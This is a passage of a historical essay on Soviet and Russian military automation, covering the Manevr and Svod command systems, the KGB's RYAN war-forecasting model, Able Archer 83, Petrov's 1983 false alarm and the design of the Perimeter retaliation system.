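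According to the lecture, after two years the system was solving everyday problems 3.1 times faster on average than officers could by hand, with 6.4 times less labour. This mattered because headquarters personnel spent as much as 70 to 80 per cent of their time on accounts, plans and records. The lecture also put the saving from better transport planning, the kind of problem Kantorovich had studied, at 100,000 to 200,000 roubles a year for a typical district. In September 1967 the defence minister ordered computers for the headquarters of every military district by 1970.

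The Leningrad system had come out of a research project called Opyt ("experience" or "experiment"), and in early 1968 Lieutenant General P. Kurochkin of the signals troops proposed using the project's approach in war. Under his plan, fronts and armies would carry civilian Minsk-22 computers in vehicles and connect them through existing communications, which would be much cheaper and quicker than designing a complete military system. Five colonels answered him in the secret edition of the journal *Military Thought*.

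The first of them, Kolgushkin, criticized the figure of 3.1 in *Speeding Up the Automation of Control Processes in Ground Forces Formations* (Kolgushkin, Chernyshev and colleagues, 1968), arguing that an enemy missile battery would still have time to fire and move away. Calculations showed that urgent data had to travel and be ready for use 20 to 30 times faster, reaching staffs two to five minutes after an event.

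Colonel Chernyshev supplied the times that staffs took in exercises to collect full reports after a massed nuclear strike. The last two columns of this table apply the rival figures to them:

| Headquarters | Time taken in exercises | 3.1 times faster | 20 to 30 times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Division | 1–2 hours | 19–39 minutes | 2–6 minutes |
| Army | 2–3 hours | 39–58 minutes | 4–9 minutes |
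| Front | 4–5 hours | 77–97 minutes | 8–15 minutes |

Chernyshev allowed only 3 to 15 minutes in total to locate an enemy nuclear weapon, decide what to do and send the order. The column for a 3.1-fold gain also overstates the benefit of Kurochkin's computers, which would speed up calculation but leave most of the reporting unchanged.

Chernyshev's group also modelled this case, in which the calculations are automated and people do all the reporting, and found that the control cycle became only 16 per cent shorter. A five-hour cycle would still take four hours and twelve minutes, whereas a 20-fold gain requires a cut of 95 per cent. The General Staff Academy's lecture describes a similar limit in exercises, where officers typically waited 60 to 90 minutes for a computer's answer. Computing took up about 5 per cent of that time, so even an infinitely fast computer would have saved only three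 to five minutes. The rest of the time went on preparing data, transmitting it and copying it into record books.

The colonels preferred an integrated system that collected data automatically from the battalions upwards. In their model, troops could start to act three or four times sooner with such a system than with one that began at army headquarters and gave divisions only transmitters. That is a large gain, but the colonels built the model themselves and supported the more expensive project. The gain is also well short of 20-fold, although Kolgushkin had asked for that only for the most urgent data.

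Colonel Malenko objected that communications were too error-prone for automation. Wire connections garbled about one character in 1,000 and radio at least one in 100, while an automated system could tolerate only one in 10,000 to 100,000. By the lecture's estimate, a front's staff had to process about a million characters a day, so wire would produce about 1,000 errors a day and radio at least 10,000, compared with the 10 to 100 the system could tolerate. A reader can often correct a misspelt word from the rest of the sentence, but coded data has no such redundancy, so a wrong digit in a map reference can go unnoticed.

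Kurochkin's remedies included sending everything three times. If errors are independent, at least two of the three copies of a character will be wrong about once in 330,000 characters by wire, which easily meets the standard, but about once in 3,400 by radio, which fails it. Sending everything three times also takes three times as long, and the staffs were already short of time.

Khabarov, the last of the five, defended the Leningrad approach. In a district staff, 30 officers spent two to two and a half months working out one plan for allocating personnel in a mobilisation. He estimated that the work took eight to ten hours with a computer, so a staff could compare several plans and then amend one in an hour or two as circumstances changed. Mobilisation planning suited computers well because the staff could assemble the data in peacetime, with no enemy moving in the meantime.

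All five colonels accepted civilian computers for peacetime work or as a temporary step. They disagreed with Kurochkin about wartime use, and the control-time condition supports their position. But an integrated system did not yet exist, and Colonel Sagaydak thought cost was only one reason. He believed the money already spent on ten years of uncoordinated work could have paid for a substantial part of such a system. No single body directed the work for the ground forces, and some of the equipment was incompatible, much as it was among the ministries' ASUs.

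### Gains without computers

Staffs could also shorten the control cycle by changing how they worked. Bogorodskiy and Khabarov (1962), in *The Use of New Technical Means in Troop Control*, drew on exercises from 1961 and 1962. Fronts then took three to six hours or more to collect information, not much longer than in 1968. The two colonels blamed long-winded reports and unclear responsibility for sending them. One army's order to join an engagement filled ten typewritten pages.

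Simple devices saved time. In one exercise, an army commander's reconnaissance order took 95 minutes to prepare and send as text, but 20 minutes as an annotated diagram sent by facsimile. Machines that sent standard signals cut the time needed to send commands to rocket troops from 15 or 20 minutes to two.

The largest gain came from holding fewer meetings. One tank army commander listened to his subordinates' reports for three hours, and commanders who worked this way took five to ten hours to reach a decision. In several districts, the commander instead sent out preliminary instructions at once and decided from a map with a few officers, while the other departments worked in parallel. One army commander who used this method reached a decision in one to one and a half hours.

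Bogorodskiy and Khabarov also wanted to stop requiring commanders to get every decision approved from above. This was another way to satisfy the control-time condition, because reports would not have to pass through several headquarters. But the proposal went against the strict centralisation of official doctrine, which may help to explain why so much of the later effort went into moving reports up the chain faster.

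### Manevr

The integrated system that Kurochkin's critics wanted was already being planned. In May 1964 the party and government had ordered an automated system for controlling all the troops of a front, later named Manevr ("manoeuvre"). Military Review's *Maneuver*, a Russian article told from the developers' side, says that the Moscow institute which drew up the first design was too busy with other systems, including the "nuclear suitcase" for the country's leaders. The job of automating staff work went instead to the Minsk bureau that had built Vozdukh-1M, one of the country's early successes in guiding aircraft.

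Manevr was meant to connect headquarters from the regiment up to the front and to include artillery, air defence, aviation and supply. The equipment for a division and its regiments filled 26 vehicles, and a front and its armies needed about 100. Manevr had to work at temperatures from −50 to +50 °C, and the designers had to stop four to seven radios in one armoured vehicle from interfering with each other. The required error rate was one in a million, or about one error in a front's daily traffic. More than 500 organisations took part.

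State tests ended in November 1981. In December 1982, more than eighteen years after the original decree, the army adopted the tactical part of the system, for divisions and regiments. An improved version was ready in 1988. Between 1989 and 1991, several districts, military academies and the headquarters of one army received individual prototypes. These included equipment for the higher levels of command, where collecting reports had taken longest.

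The makers' account describes Manevr as extremely reliable and equal to the best foreign systems. Manevr was supposed to shorten the control cycle at least tenfold, and the account lists this among the problems the designers solved, but it gives no measured times. Manevr passed state tests and entered service, which is evidence that the equipment worked but weaker evidence that a division at war could have collected its reports in minutes.

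Independent evidence is thin and less favorable. McDermott and Bartles (2020) write in *The Russian Military Decision-Making Process & Automated Command and Control* that a lack of technical means repeatedly delayed Soviet and Russian attempts to build a modern command network. In the early 2000s the armed forces still could not pass digital communications through the chain of command and relied on paper. But McDermott and Bartles did not examine Manevr, and they date interest in an integrated system from the early 1970s, several years after the decree. The armed forces had also lost much of their funding after 1991, and the Minsk institute was by then in independent Belarus. Manevr may therefore have worked better in the 1980s than the army's later reliance on paper suggests, but it clearly did not change the army's habits permanently.

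### What officers reserved for the commander

Soviet officers who promoted computers insisted that commanders would keep their role. Anureyev and Khabarov told their students that "a commander's decision is always something more than the simple total of calculations". They recommended linear programming for distributing nuclear warheads among targets and game theory for choosing the size of a reserve, but said officers had to combine such methods with logic and intuition.

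Marshal Matvei Zakharov, the chief of the General Staff, agreed in *The Status of Electronic Computer Equipment* (1970) that computers did not replace the creative work of commanders and staffs. He wanted the forces to begin with separate calculations, then automate whole areas of staff work, and finally link many headquarters in one system. He reported that one directorate of the General Staff had saved 700,000 roubles in a year, among other benefits. He also admitted that some programs were out of date before they were finished, and that staffs had automated individual problems without studying how information moved between them.

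These statements were partly meant to reassure officers whose work was about to change, but there were also practical reasons to doubt that a computer could take over. In their 1977 textbook *Fundamentals of Tactical Command and Control*, Ivanov, Savel'yev and Shemanskiy pointed out that a commander cannot demand reports from the enemy or give him orders, and can only try to influence what he does. They also warned that a useful program needs a complete mathematical description of the combat it deals with. Only experienced officers could supply this description, and they expected the task to be very difficult. They presented much of their discussion of automation as the view of foreign armies. They still expected commanders to need a map, and saw no reason to require less skill from officers in using one.

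None of this clearly separates helping a commander from deciding for him. By 1970 the General Staff was using computers to recommend how to allocate strategic weapons among targets. An officer could reject the recommendation, but if he had no time to work out another, the program's assumptions would largely determine the decision. The lecture's definition of an automated system covers the officer's authority to decide, but not how much of the decision he can check.

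### From YeSU-TZ to Svod

Russia started again in 2000, when President Vladimir Putin ordered a unified control system for the tactical level (YeSU-TZ). In brigade-level trials in 2010, officers complained that its displays were too detailed and complicated. A large exercise in 2012, Kavkaz, exposed more than 200 flaws. The General Staff recommended cancelling the contract, but the senior official Dmitry Rogozin intervened to save it.

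McDermott and Bartles report that testers attributed 160 of the flaws to human error. The army responded with more training, though the complicated displays may have caused some of these errors. By 2016 the defence ministry considered the tests successful. But equipping one brigade cost an estimated 8 billion roubles, about $123 million. The airborne troops also had a separate system, which made it harder to share information with the ground forces.

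The war in Ukraine led Russia to stop giving priority to one comprehensive command system and put more effort into software for particular tactical tasks, according to *How Russia Is Reshaping Command and Control for AI-Enabled Warfare*, a paper by the American think tank CSIS. CSIS links this change to drones, which carry out up to 80 per cent of Russian fire missions.

The main example is Svod, which gives units a shared picture of the battlefield. The defence minister, Andrei Belousov, announced trials in August 2025. NATO C2COE's *Russian SVOD and Tactical C2 Integration*, which draws on open reports, describes a protected network that combines reconnaissance feeds, map overlays and data on the state of units.

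In July 2026 the commander of the "Centre" group of forces, Konstantin Nechaev, told Belousov that his troops had used Svod for ten months and that it had allowed them to automate fire against the enemy. The government newspaper *Rossiyskaya Gazeta* quoted him as saying that all the units using it spoke only well of it, but unanimous praise in a general's report to his minister is weak evidence of how well the system works. At the same meeting, according to the state news site Vesti, Belousov ordered changes to make Svod assess the actions of drone crews more accurately. He was therefore not satisfied with the accuracy of its data, perhaps because crews had exaggerated their results or because it is hard to see what a drone has hit.

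The deputy defence minister Dmitry Shcherbinin told *Kommersant* in November that all six Russian groups of forces were using Svod "to some extent" by September 2026. He described it as a collection of connected services, not an automated system for troop control. It supplies information to people at different levels, including ordinary soldiers, and lets neighbouring units exchange targets directly. This is a more modest aim than Manevr's, and it deals with the reporting that Kurochkin's computers would have left to people. His description is compatible with Nechaev's claim if the automated fire control is a separate component connected to Svod, as Vesti describes it. The figure of six groups shows how widely the ministry has introduced Svod, but gives little indication of how many units depend on it or how much faster they act.

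Svod has also revived the idea of a computerised Gosplan. In an October 2026 column for the Russian newspaper *Zavtra*, Andrei Fefelov proposed applying Svod's principles, such as common data standards and compatible equipment, first to railways, energy and other critical infrastructure, and then to the most important factories. He warned that a computer fed distorted local figures would turn them into "strategic lies". He conceded that an army has a clear purpose and a chain of command, while a state has to respond to the wishes of many people and organisations.

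## RYAN: a computer model for forecasting nuclear attack

In the late 1970s the KGB used a computer to assess whether the Soviet Union had become so weak that the United States might risk a surprise nuclear attack. Soviet engineers could test a fighter-guidance computer against a real target, but nobody could test this assessment in the same way. The programme's name, RYAN, comes from the Russian words for "nuclear missile attack". Some documents call it VRYAN, with a V for "surprise".

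RYAN was the name of both a computer model and a worldwide intelligence effort. The model compared Soviet strength with American strength and gave the result as a number. It dealt with a danger that built up over years. The intelligence officers watched for signs that the West was preparing an attack, which might be only days away.

### The index

The fullest description of the model is in *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), a report by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board in the United States. The report stayed secret until 2015, and many of its sources are blacked out in the released version. In *The 1983 War Scare Declassified and For Real*, Jones, Blanton and Harper (2015) think the report's new details about RYAN probably came from Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was secretly working for the British. The published Soviet and East German files contain neither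 the program nor its weights.

According to the board, the KGB developed the model in the mid-1970s and began using it in 1979. The KGB had told the Politburo that it could no longer assess the strategic balance without such a model. The database held 40,000 weighted elements, and about 200 employees kept it up to date. Gosplan supplied secret figures on the state budget, the labour force, natural resources and currency reserves. Many such figures came through the same chain of reports used for the economic plan, so false reporting by factories could have affected the model too.

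The model set the combined economic, military and political power of the United States at 100 and expressed Soviet power on the same scale:

| Soviet score | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 70 | A desirable margin of safety |
| 60 | Safe against an American first strike |
| 45 | The model's result in 1984 |
| 40 | The critical threshold |

The KGB sent results to the Politburo once a month. Some officers had at first hoped that technical progress would raise the score, but the score fell. If it dropped below 40, the KGB and the military would tell the political leaders that they could no longer guarantee the country's security. According to one passage, whose source is redacted, the Soviet Union would then attack first within a few weeks. But the advisory board found no sign that the military had tied any operational plan to the model, or that the Politburo had made contingency plans based on it.

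### Where the weights came from

The KGB's specialists reportedly chose the elements by asking which factors had been decisive in the Second World War. In that war, a country with more labour and raw materials could replace its lost tanks over several years, but a nuclear war might leave neither side time to replace anything.

How the specialists set the weights is unknown, and so is the formula. But a simple weighted average shows how much depends on them. Suppose the Soviet Union has 100 per cent of American strength in nuclear forces, 50 per cent in economic output and 30 per cent in technology:

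| Weight on nuclear forces | Weight on output | Weight on technology | Soviet score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 20% | 20% | 76 |
| 40% | 30% | 30% | 64 |
| 10% | 50% | 40% | 47 |

The same country is comfortably safe in the first row and close to the critical threshold in the last, even though nothing about its missiles has changed.

A low score did not necessarily make an attack tempting. American simulations suggested that after a surprise attack, Soviet forces could have delivered only about a quarter of the 6,100 warheads their war plans required. That shortfall would have alarmed a Soviet planner, but an American president would still have had to expect about 1,500 nuclear warheads in return. Marshal Nikolai Ogarkov, the chief of the General Staff, made a similar argument publicly in September 1983, writing that the defender would always have enough weapons left to cause "unacceptable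 damage". He was warning Washington, so he had a reason to sound confident. But if he was right, a fall in the score from 60 to 45 meant much less than the KGB thought.

It is hard to think of an outcome that would have shown the weights to be wrong. A peaceful year with a score of 45 fitted the model, because the score was still above 40. If it had fallen to 39 and no attack had come, the KGB could have credited its own vigilance. If the Soviet Union had struck first, its leaders would never have learned whether the Americans had been about to attack. An American attack while the score was high would have counted against the model, but too late for anyone to correct the weights.

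The model's premise was that the United States might be inclined to attack once it had decisive superiority. The United States had been the only country with nuclear weapons until 1949 and had not attacked the Soviet Union in that time, which was some evidence against the premise.

The KGB's fear came more from 1941, when Germany invaded and caught the Soviet Union unprepared. The historian Miles notes in *The War Scare That Wasn't* that the top commanders of the 1980s had come of age during that war. In March 1981, the KGB's chairman, Yuri Andropov, told KGB officers in a secret speech "not to miss the real risk of the outbreak of war" (National Security Archive, 2018). Officers under such an order can be punished for missing an attack, but the order sets no limit on false alarms. The model had a similar bias because the KGB used it to estimate when the Americans would be strong enough to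 attack, and mostly assumed that they might then do so.

A leader who treated a score of 40 as a reason to strike would have trusted the result far more than its inputs warranted. It is less clear whether any leader did so. The advisory board guessed that the model impressed the Politburo because almost all Politburo members had trained as engineers. Others in Moscow were wary of such machines, including Vadim Zagladin, a senior party official. In 1985 he pointed out that American warning computers had mistaken flocks of geese for Soviet attacks, and he thought the government should be just as sceptical of Soviet systems.

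### The 292 indicators

The search for warning signs began in earnest in May 1981, when Andropov addressed a KGB conference with Brezhnev present. In February 1983 Moscow sent detailed instructions to the KGB's residencies (offices) in NATO countries. Moscow expected an attack to follow seven to ten days after a preliminary decision in the West. Residencies had to report every two weeks, even if they had found nothing new.

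By November 1984 the KGB had a catalogue of indicators, which Schaefer, Jones and Fischer, in *Forecasting Nuclear War*, published in translation from the files of the Stasi, the East German security ministry. It lists 292 signs in five areas:

| Area | Examples |
|---|---|
| Political | Unusually full car parks at the White House; officials abruptly leaving dinners and receptions |
| Military | Extra maintenance of nuclear missiles; protective suits for troops |
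| Intelligence services | Mass destruction of documents at Western embassies |
| Civil defence | Large blood drives; museums closing to move their collections |
| Economic | Transfers of major assets to banks in neutral countries; mass slaughter of livestock |

Some of this was sensible. Soviet intelligence had identified the two aircraft from which an American president would command a nuclear war, and a change in their routine would have been worth knowing about. But Benjamin Fischer, a retired CIA officer and one of the collection's three editors, thinks the scheme belonged to an earlier age, when states needed time to mobilise. About a third of American strategic nuclear forces were on permanent alert and could have attacked without preparations such as slaughtering cattle. Fischer suspects that the KGB's researchers had reused the lessons of 1941.

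He also found no sign that they had ranked the indicators or given them numerical weights, as the model did with its 40,000 elements. There is also no known threshold for how many indicators would have meant war. This matters because some indicators would appear by chance. In 1986 the East Germans reported that they could at least partly cover 226 of the 292. If each of these had a 5 per cent chance of appearing in an ordinary fortnight, about 11 would appear in a typical one.

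Even a well-chosen threshold would have produced mostly false alarms. Suppose that 30 signs appear together before 90 per cent of attacks and in only 1 per cent of peaceful fortnights, and that the chance of an attack in any fortnight is 1 in 10,000. When the alarm sounds, the probability of an attack is

(0.9 × 0.0001) / (0.9 × 0.0001 + 0.01 × 0.9999),

which is about 0.9 per cent. The alarm is worth investigating, but more than 99 times in 100 it is false.

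### Reports that nobody in London believed

Gordievsky described RYAN as a "vicious circle". Moscow asked for alarming signs, and residencies had to send them even if their officers did not believe them. Moscow then became alarmed by the reports and asked for more.

The advisory board gives several examples from London. In March 1984 the residency sent a top-priority cable, marked "of strategic importance", about a cruise missile exercise at the Greenham Common air base, which it had read about in a British newspaper. A junior officer sent another urgent message after listening to the BBC. The residency also reported a local blood donor campaign, because blood drives were on the list, and Moscow singled out this report for praise.

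None of the London officers who worked on political reporting for RYAN believed that an attack was close, and two of them told their chief that Moscow was mistaken. The residency often failed to send its fortnightly reports, and Moscow had to keep reminding it. When the officers did report, they sent the bad news Moscow wanted, for much the same reason that factory directors had sent it good news. Because they had to send these reports whatever they believed, the reports contained very little information about the danger of war.

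KGB reports from abroad also usually left out their specific sources, which made it easy to count the same evidence several times. Suppose an analyst in Moscow thinks each independent report triples the odds of an attack. Three independent reports would therefore multiply the odds by 27. But if the reports come from residencies in three cities that all read the same newspaper story, he should triple the odds only once.

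Senior officers saw the problem. In August 1984 Lev Shapkin, a deputy head of KGB foreign intelligence, discussed "the problem of not getting deceived" with Markus Wolf, head of the Stasi's foreign intelligence service. In his memoirs Wolf called the exercise a burdensome waste of time. There is therefore good evidence that officers reported what they did not believe, but less evidence that their reports frightened the leaders, because there is no record of how the leaders reacted.

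### Able Archer 83

NATO held its annual Able Archer exercise from 7 to 11 November 1983. In it, headquarters staff practised the procedures for releasing nuclear weapons. It came at the end of Autumn Forge, a much larger series of exercises that involved troops. That year the staff tried out new release procedures and moved imaginary forces through each stage of alert. In its February instructions, the KGB had warned that the West might hide preparations for an attack behind manoeuvres.

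The Soviet-led Warsaw Pact reacted more strongly than in earlier years. The advisory board reported that the alliance made more than 36 reconnaissance flights and that helicopters took nuclear weapons from storage to the units that would use them. Air units suspended other flights from 4 to 10 November, probably to keep as many aircraft as possible ready for combat. Lieutenant General Leonard Perroots, an American air force intelligence chief in Europe, decided not to recommend a matching alert. The board concluded that the United States might have "inadvertently" placed its relations with the Soviet Union "on a hair trigger". It also criticised intelligence estimates from 1984 that dismissed Soviet fears as propaganda.

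The board had read hundreds of documents and conducted more than 75 interviews, but it interviewed only American and British officials. Miles worked from Warsaw Pact archives and found evidence of much less alarm. An East German military study written before the exercise already described its script, including the use of nuclear weapons, and explained that this did not reflect NATO's real view of the situation. A Stasi spy at NATO headquarters reported no preparations for war. At its next meeting, on 15 November, the Politburo discussed only domestic matters. Miles also argues that officers who expected a surprise attack would not have dismissed the satellite alarm of September 1983 so quickly.

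Much of the case for a near-disaster depends on Gordievsky, who remembered an urgent telegram of 8 or 9 November about an alert at American bases, but no one has found the telegram. Miles adds that RYAN was still a research project. In October 1983 Vladimir Kryuchkov, the head of KGB foreign intelligence, told Wolf that the "central and fundamental decisions have yet to be taken".

This is hard to reconcile with an index that had supposedly been going to the Politburo every month since about 1979. One possible explanation is that there were two computer systems. The files Miles used mostly concern a system for analysing indicators, which was clearly unfinished, while the board's informants described a model of the balance of power. If so, Miles has shown that the indicator system could not have given a warning in 1983, but has not shown that the index was not in use. Officers in some residencies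 had also begun sending fortnightly reports by then, whether or not a computer was processing them.

The National Security Archive answers the sceptics with Soviet sources. On 19 November 1983 the defence minister, Dmitry Ustinov, wrote in *Pravda* that NATO exercises were becoming hard to distinguish from real preparations for aggression. Missing Politburo minutes may prove little, since Andropov, who had become party leader in 1982, was seriously ill and governed from his hospital bed. Miles replies that Andropov's security staff remembered no emergency visits. Both sides cite General Viktor Yesin of the missile forces, whose testimony partly supports each. He recalled a heightened combat alert and said that officers knew they were watching an exercise but could not completely rule out an attack.

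The Archive accepts that there is no evidence of an imminent Soviet launch, which narrows the disagreement. Some commanders were probably worried enough to take precautions, but that is well short of leaders preparing to strike. The index has the weakest connection to these events, because the only score in the board's report is from 1984, after the exercise, and no known document links a score to any decision. By the middle of that year, KGB officers in London and Moscow felt that the demand for RYAN reports was becoming a ritual, although the score was nearing its critical value. However, the KGB created 300 posts for RYAN that July and had filled about 50 of them by August.

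The Stasi and KGB files confirm Andropov's orders, the catalogue and the doubts that officers had at the time. They are much less useful for November 1983, because the Stasi began systematic collection only in 1985, its foreign intelligence service destroyed most of its files before German unification, and the KGB's central archives remain largely closed. The published monthly reports on RYAN run from August 1986 to April 1989. One of them mentions without alarm that NATO had "simulated" the change from peace to war in Able Archer 87, but it was written under Mikhail Gorbachev, when East-West relations were much better.

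The files also do not settle what Andropov believed. Anatoly Dobrynin, the long-serving Soviet ambassador in Washington, recalled that Andropov was probably the only Soviet leader he had served who thought an attack could come at any moment. But in July 1981 Andropov told the head of the Stasi that the Americans were preparing for war but were not willing to start one, and that they hoped to win by gaining superiority, though he added, "Maybe I am wrong."

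## Human judgment in missile warning and nuclear retaliation

The KGB hoped that RYAN would give Soviet leaders days of warning before a nuclear attack. If RYAN missed the signs, they would have to depend on radars and satellites, which could detect missiles only after launch, leaving them minutes to decide how to respond.

### Minutes before impact

Anureyev and Khabarov worked out how many minutes in their 1968 lecture, which the CIA later translated. Soviet missiles needed some time to launch, 3 minutes for newer types and 20 for older ones. Whatever remained before the American warheads arrived was available for the control cycle, which meant confirming the warning, deciding and sending the order:

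| Soviet missiles | Source of warning | Minutes left if Polaris missiles attack | Minutes left if Minuteman missiles attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newer | Radar | 12 | 14 |
| Newer | Satellite | 17 | 30 |
| Older | Radar | −5 | −3 |
| Older | Satellite | 0 | 13 |

Polaris missiles came from submarines and Minuteman missiles from silos in the United States. A negative number means the warheads would land before the Soviet missile could launch, even if the staff took no time. Adding the launch times back gives a total warning time of 15 to 17 minutes from radar and 20 to 33 minutes from satellites. The satellite figures were a forecast. Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, writes that the Soviet Union began developing warning satellites in the early 1970s and accepted the system for service in December 1982.

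Short warning times made automation hard to resist. Machines could carry the alarm to Moscow and the order to the silos much faster than officers with telephones, but they could not help the leaders think faster. If 12 minutes are available, and checking the alarm takes 3, getting the leaders on the line takes 4 and sending the order takes 2, the leaders have 3 minutes to decide. *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* (Burr and Savranskaya, 2009) includes a Soviet general's recollection of a 1972 exercise in which officers asked Brezhnev to push a button. By his account, Brezhnev trembled and asked his defence minister whether it was definitely an exercise.

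Launch on warning means firing missiles because sensors report an attack, before any enemy warhead has exploded. It lets a country use missiles that the attack would destroy, but if the sensors are wrong, it starts a war. *Does Russia have a launch-on-warning posture?* (Podvig, 2019) uses notes by Gennady Khromov, who worked with the government's Military-Industrial Commission, to explain the alternatives. In a launch under attack, the country fires after the first warheads have exploded but while others are still on the way. In retaliation after a ride-out, it waits out the attack and then fires its surviving missiles.

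According to Khromov, the Soviet Union never relied on launch on warning. At the end of the 1960s, a government commission chose to ride out an attack before retaliating, which required stronger silos and communications that would survive the attack. Launch under attack became a serious option only in the 1980s, after engineers had hardened missiles to fly through the effects of nearby explosions.

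Podvig describes a procedure that fits this choice. In peacetime the launch equipment physically could not carry out a launch order. After an alarm, the General Staff would connect the General Secretary, the defence minister, the chief of the General Staff and perhaps others in a conference call. If they agreed, they could send a "preliminary command", which made a launch possible but did not order one, and then wait for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. Even after an explosion they could choose not to respond, for example if a single missile seemed to be an accident.

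Podvig adds that satellites did not really give the leaders longer to decide. Satellites detected a launch earlier than radar did, but leaders who wanted radar confirmation would have had to wait for the missiles to come into the radars' view. Against Minuteman missiles, that wait would have cut their decision time from 30 minutes back to 14.

Other sources disagree about the policy. The Federation of American Scientists' page *Strategic Command and Control* describes the Soviet system as built on launch on warning. Viktor Surikov, a former deputy director of a missile research institute, went further in a 1993 interview for *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985* (1995), a Pentagon study by Hines, Mishulovich and Shull. He said the basic Soviet posture was to strike first if an American attack seemed imminent, because the leaders who understood the forces best did not believe they could survive an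 attack and respond.

Khromov and Surikov were both insiders, but neither account includes the war plans that would settle the matter. They may also be describing different things, since Khromov explained what the procedure required and Surikov explained what some leaders expected to do. The procedure allowed Soviet leaders to wait but could not force them to, and Podvig himself accepts that launch on warning was technically possible, though extremely risky.

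### The alarm of 26 September 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was in charge of Serpukhov-15, the command centre south of Moscow that received the satellites' data. Russia Matters' *Nuclear Near Miss* (2018) describes him as a software engineer who spent most of his time fine-tuning the warning system's programs. The system had entered service nine months earlier, before it was fully ready. That night it reported one missile launch from the United States, then four more. The computer classified this as a missile attack and automatically sent the alarm up the chain of command, probably as far as the General Staff.

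Petrov's duty was to check the alarm and tell the headquarters of the early-warning army whether it was real. He controlled no missiles and had no authority to order a launch. His crew tested the equipment and the software and found nothing wrong. But the picture from the satellite's sensors did not confirm the launches, and Petrov reported that the alarm was false.

He later gave several reasons. A surprise attack seemed unlikely to him, even in that tense autumn. If the United States did attack, he expected it to use far more than five missiles. The system was also new, and he knew it produced false alarms.

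Sunlight reflected from high clouds probably caused the false alarm. *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000) reconstructed the position of the satellite on duty, Cosmos 1382, which was almost 32,000 kilometres up. It was watching the missile fields around Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana at a grazing angle, so that the atmosphere would absorb most of the reflected sunlight. Near the autumn equinox, however, the sun, the missile fields and the satellite could line up so that high clouds reflected sunlight towards the satellite. To the infrared sensors, the reflections would have looked like the hot gas behind a missile, and the computer would have counted new launches as the light caught different clouds.

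Forden and colleagues call this explanation a guess because it assumes there were high clouds over Montana. Two pieces of evidence support it. A commission of inquiry reportedly found that the software had misread the signal in difficult lighting, and the following year the Soviet Union apparently began watching the same missile fields from a different angle with another satellite.

Other Soviet accounts confirm a serious false alarm in 1983, although one semi-official history puts it in July. Petrov is the main source for what happened in the control room, for his reasons, and for the claim that investigators tried to make him a scapegoat for a system that others had rushed into service. Podvig finds no reason to doubt his account of the night.

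Podvig (2022), in *Did Stanislav Petrov save the world in 1983?*, argues that Petrov probably did not prevent a war. There were at least three levels of command above him, and officers at one of them would almost certainly have recognised the alarm as false. If they had not, the leaders would at most have sent the preliminary command. This conclusion depends on the accuracy of Khromov's testimony that the leaders would have waited for explosions.

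Petrov's decision still mattered. He did not know what his superiors would do, and they had less evidence about the alarm than he did. He also had to contradict a machine whose designers were particularly proud that computers, not people, made the assessment.

Earlier false alarms had ended without a launch too. On 13 January 1978, the commander of a radar site in the Far East ran its combat computer in training mode to show a visiting party official how the system worked. He had not told higher headquarters. The computer reported a missile attack from China, and the alarm reached the General Staff. The early-warning army cancelled it about seven minutes before the simulated missiles would have landed.

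### What a single alarm was worth

The calculation used earlier for the KGB's indicators, an application of Bayes' theorem, also works for Petrov's alarm. Suppose the chance of an American attack that night was 1 in 100,000, the chance of a false alarm was 1 in 1,000, and a real attack was certain to set off the alarm. (All of these figures are invented.) The probability that an alarm meant an attack was then

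0.00001 / (0.00001 + 0.001 × 0.99999),

or about 1 in 100. The alarm made an attack about a thousand times more likely than it had been that morning, but it was still probably false.

The small number of missiles made a real attack even less likely. If 1 real attack in 50 would begin with about five missiles, while half of all false alarms would show about that many, then seeing five multiplies the odds of an attack by 0.02/0.5, or 0.04. This lowers the probability to about 1 in 2,500.

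The result depends heavily on how likely an attack was before the alarm. The next table compares Petrov's night with a severe crisis in which that chance is 1 in 100. The last row assumes that a radar also reports an attack, and that it has the same false alarm rate as the satellite but shares none of its causes of error.

| Evidence | Probability of attack, ordinary night | Probability of attack, severe crisis |
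|---|---|---|
| Satellite alarm | 1% | 91% |
| Satellite alarm showing five missiles | 0.04% | 29% |
| Separate satellite and radar alarms | 91% | 99.99% |

An officer who was right to dismiss a warning of five missiles in 1983 might therefore have been reckless to dismiss it during a crisis. Petrov judged the alarm partly by what he knew about politics and war, which the satellite's software did not take into account. But this knowledge could also mislead an officer. If the KGB's indicators had convinced him that an attack was close, he would have started in the right-hand column. A second sensor helps a great deal, provided the two do not fail for the same reason. In 1978 the alarm reached several command centres, but it came to all of them from the same computer, which was running a training program.

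Petrov's belief that nobody starts a war with five missiles also had a weakness, because a few missiles might be enough for an attacker who wanted only to kill the leaders in Moscow. If those leaders planned to wait for nuclear explosions before retaliating, the first explosion could kill them.

### How Perimeter was meant to work

Soviet engineers designed Perimeter to deal with such an attack. Beudot's *Nuclear Nihilism, Creating the Soviet Dead Hand* dates the start of development to 1974. By the early 1980s Soviet leaders were especially worried about the American Pershing II missile, which they thought could reach Moscow from western Europe in about six minutes. That was less than the shortest radar warning time given in the 1968 lecture.

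Podvig's paper and the published recollections of participants agree on the main steps:

1. In a crisis, the leaders or the General Staff authorise a reserve command post to act if it has to. In peacetime, the post has no such authority.
2. Sensors look for signs of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory, such as flashes, shaking ground, radiation and changes in air pressure.
3. The post checks whether it can still reach the leadership and the General Staff's central command post.
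4. If there have been explosions and nobody answers, the officers on duty can order a launch.
5. Command rockets take off and broadcast the order to missiles across the country as they fly over them.

All the conditions must be met at the same time. An earthquake and a broken telephone cable should not lead to a launch in peacetime, because nobody has authorised the post. If the leaders authorise it and then survive an attack, the decision stays with them. David Hoffman, the American journalist who wrote *The Dead Hand*, told Daily Kos (2009) that three or four officers worked in a concrete globe deep underground with a checklist of these conditions.

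The command rockets carried a radio transmitter in place of a warhead, so they could send launch orders if an attack cut the cables and destroyed the radio stations that normally carried orders to the silos. *Russia's Doomsday Weapons* (Blair, 1993) describes a test on 13 November 1984. Officers in a simulated war room in Leningrad sent a message to a radio station near Moscow, which passed a launch order to a command rocket at the Kapustin Yar test site. The rocket relayed the order from space to a missile in Kazakhstan, which flew to a target area in Kamchatka. American intelligence tracked two launches 40 minutes apart and saw nothing unusual in them.

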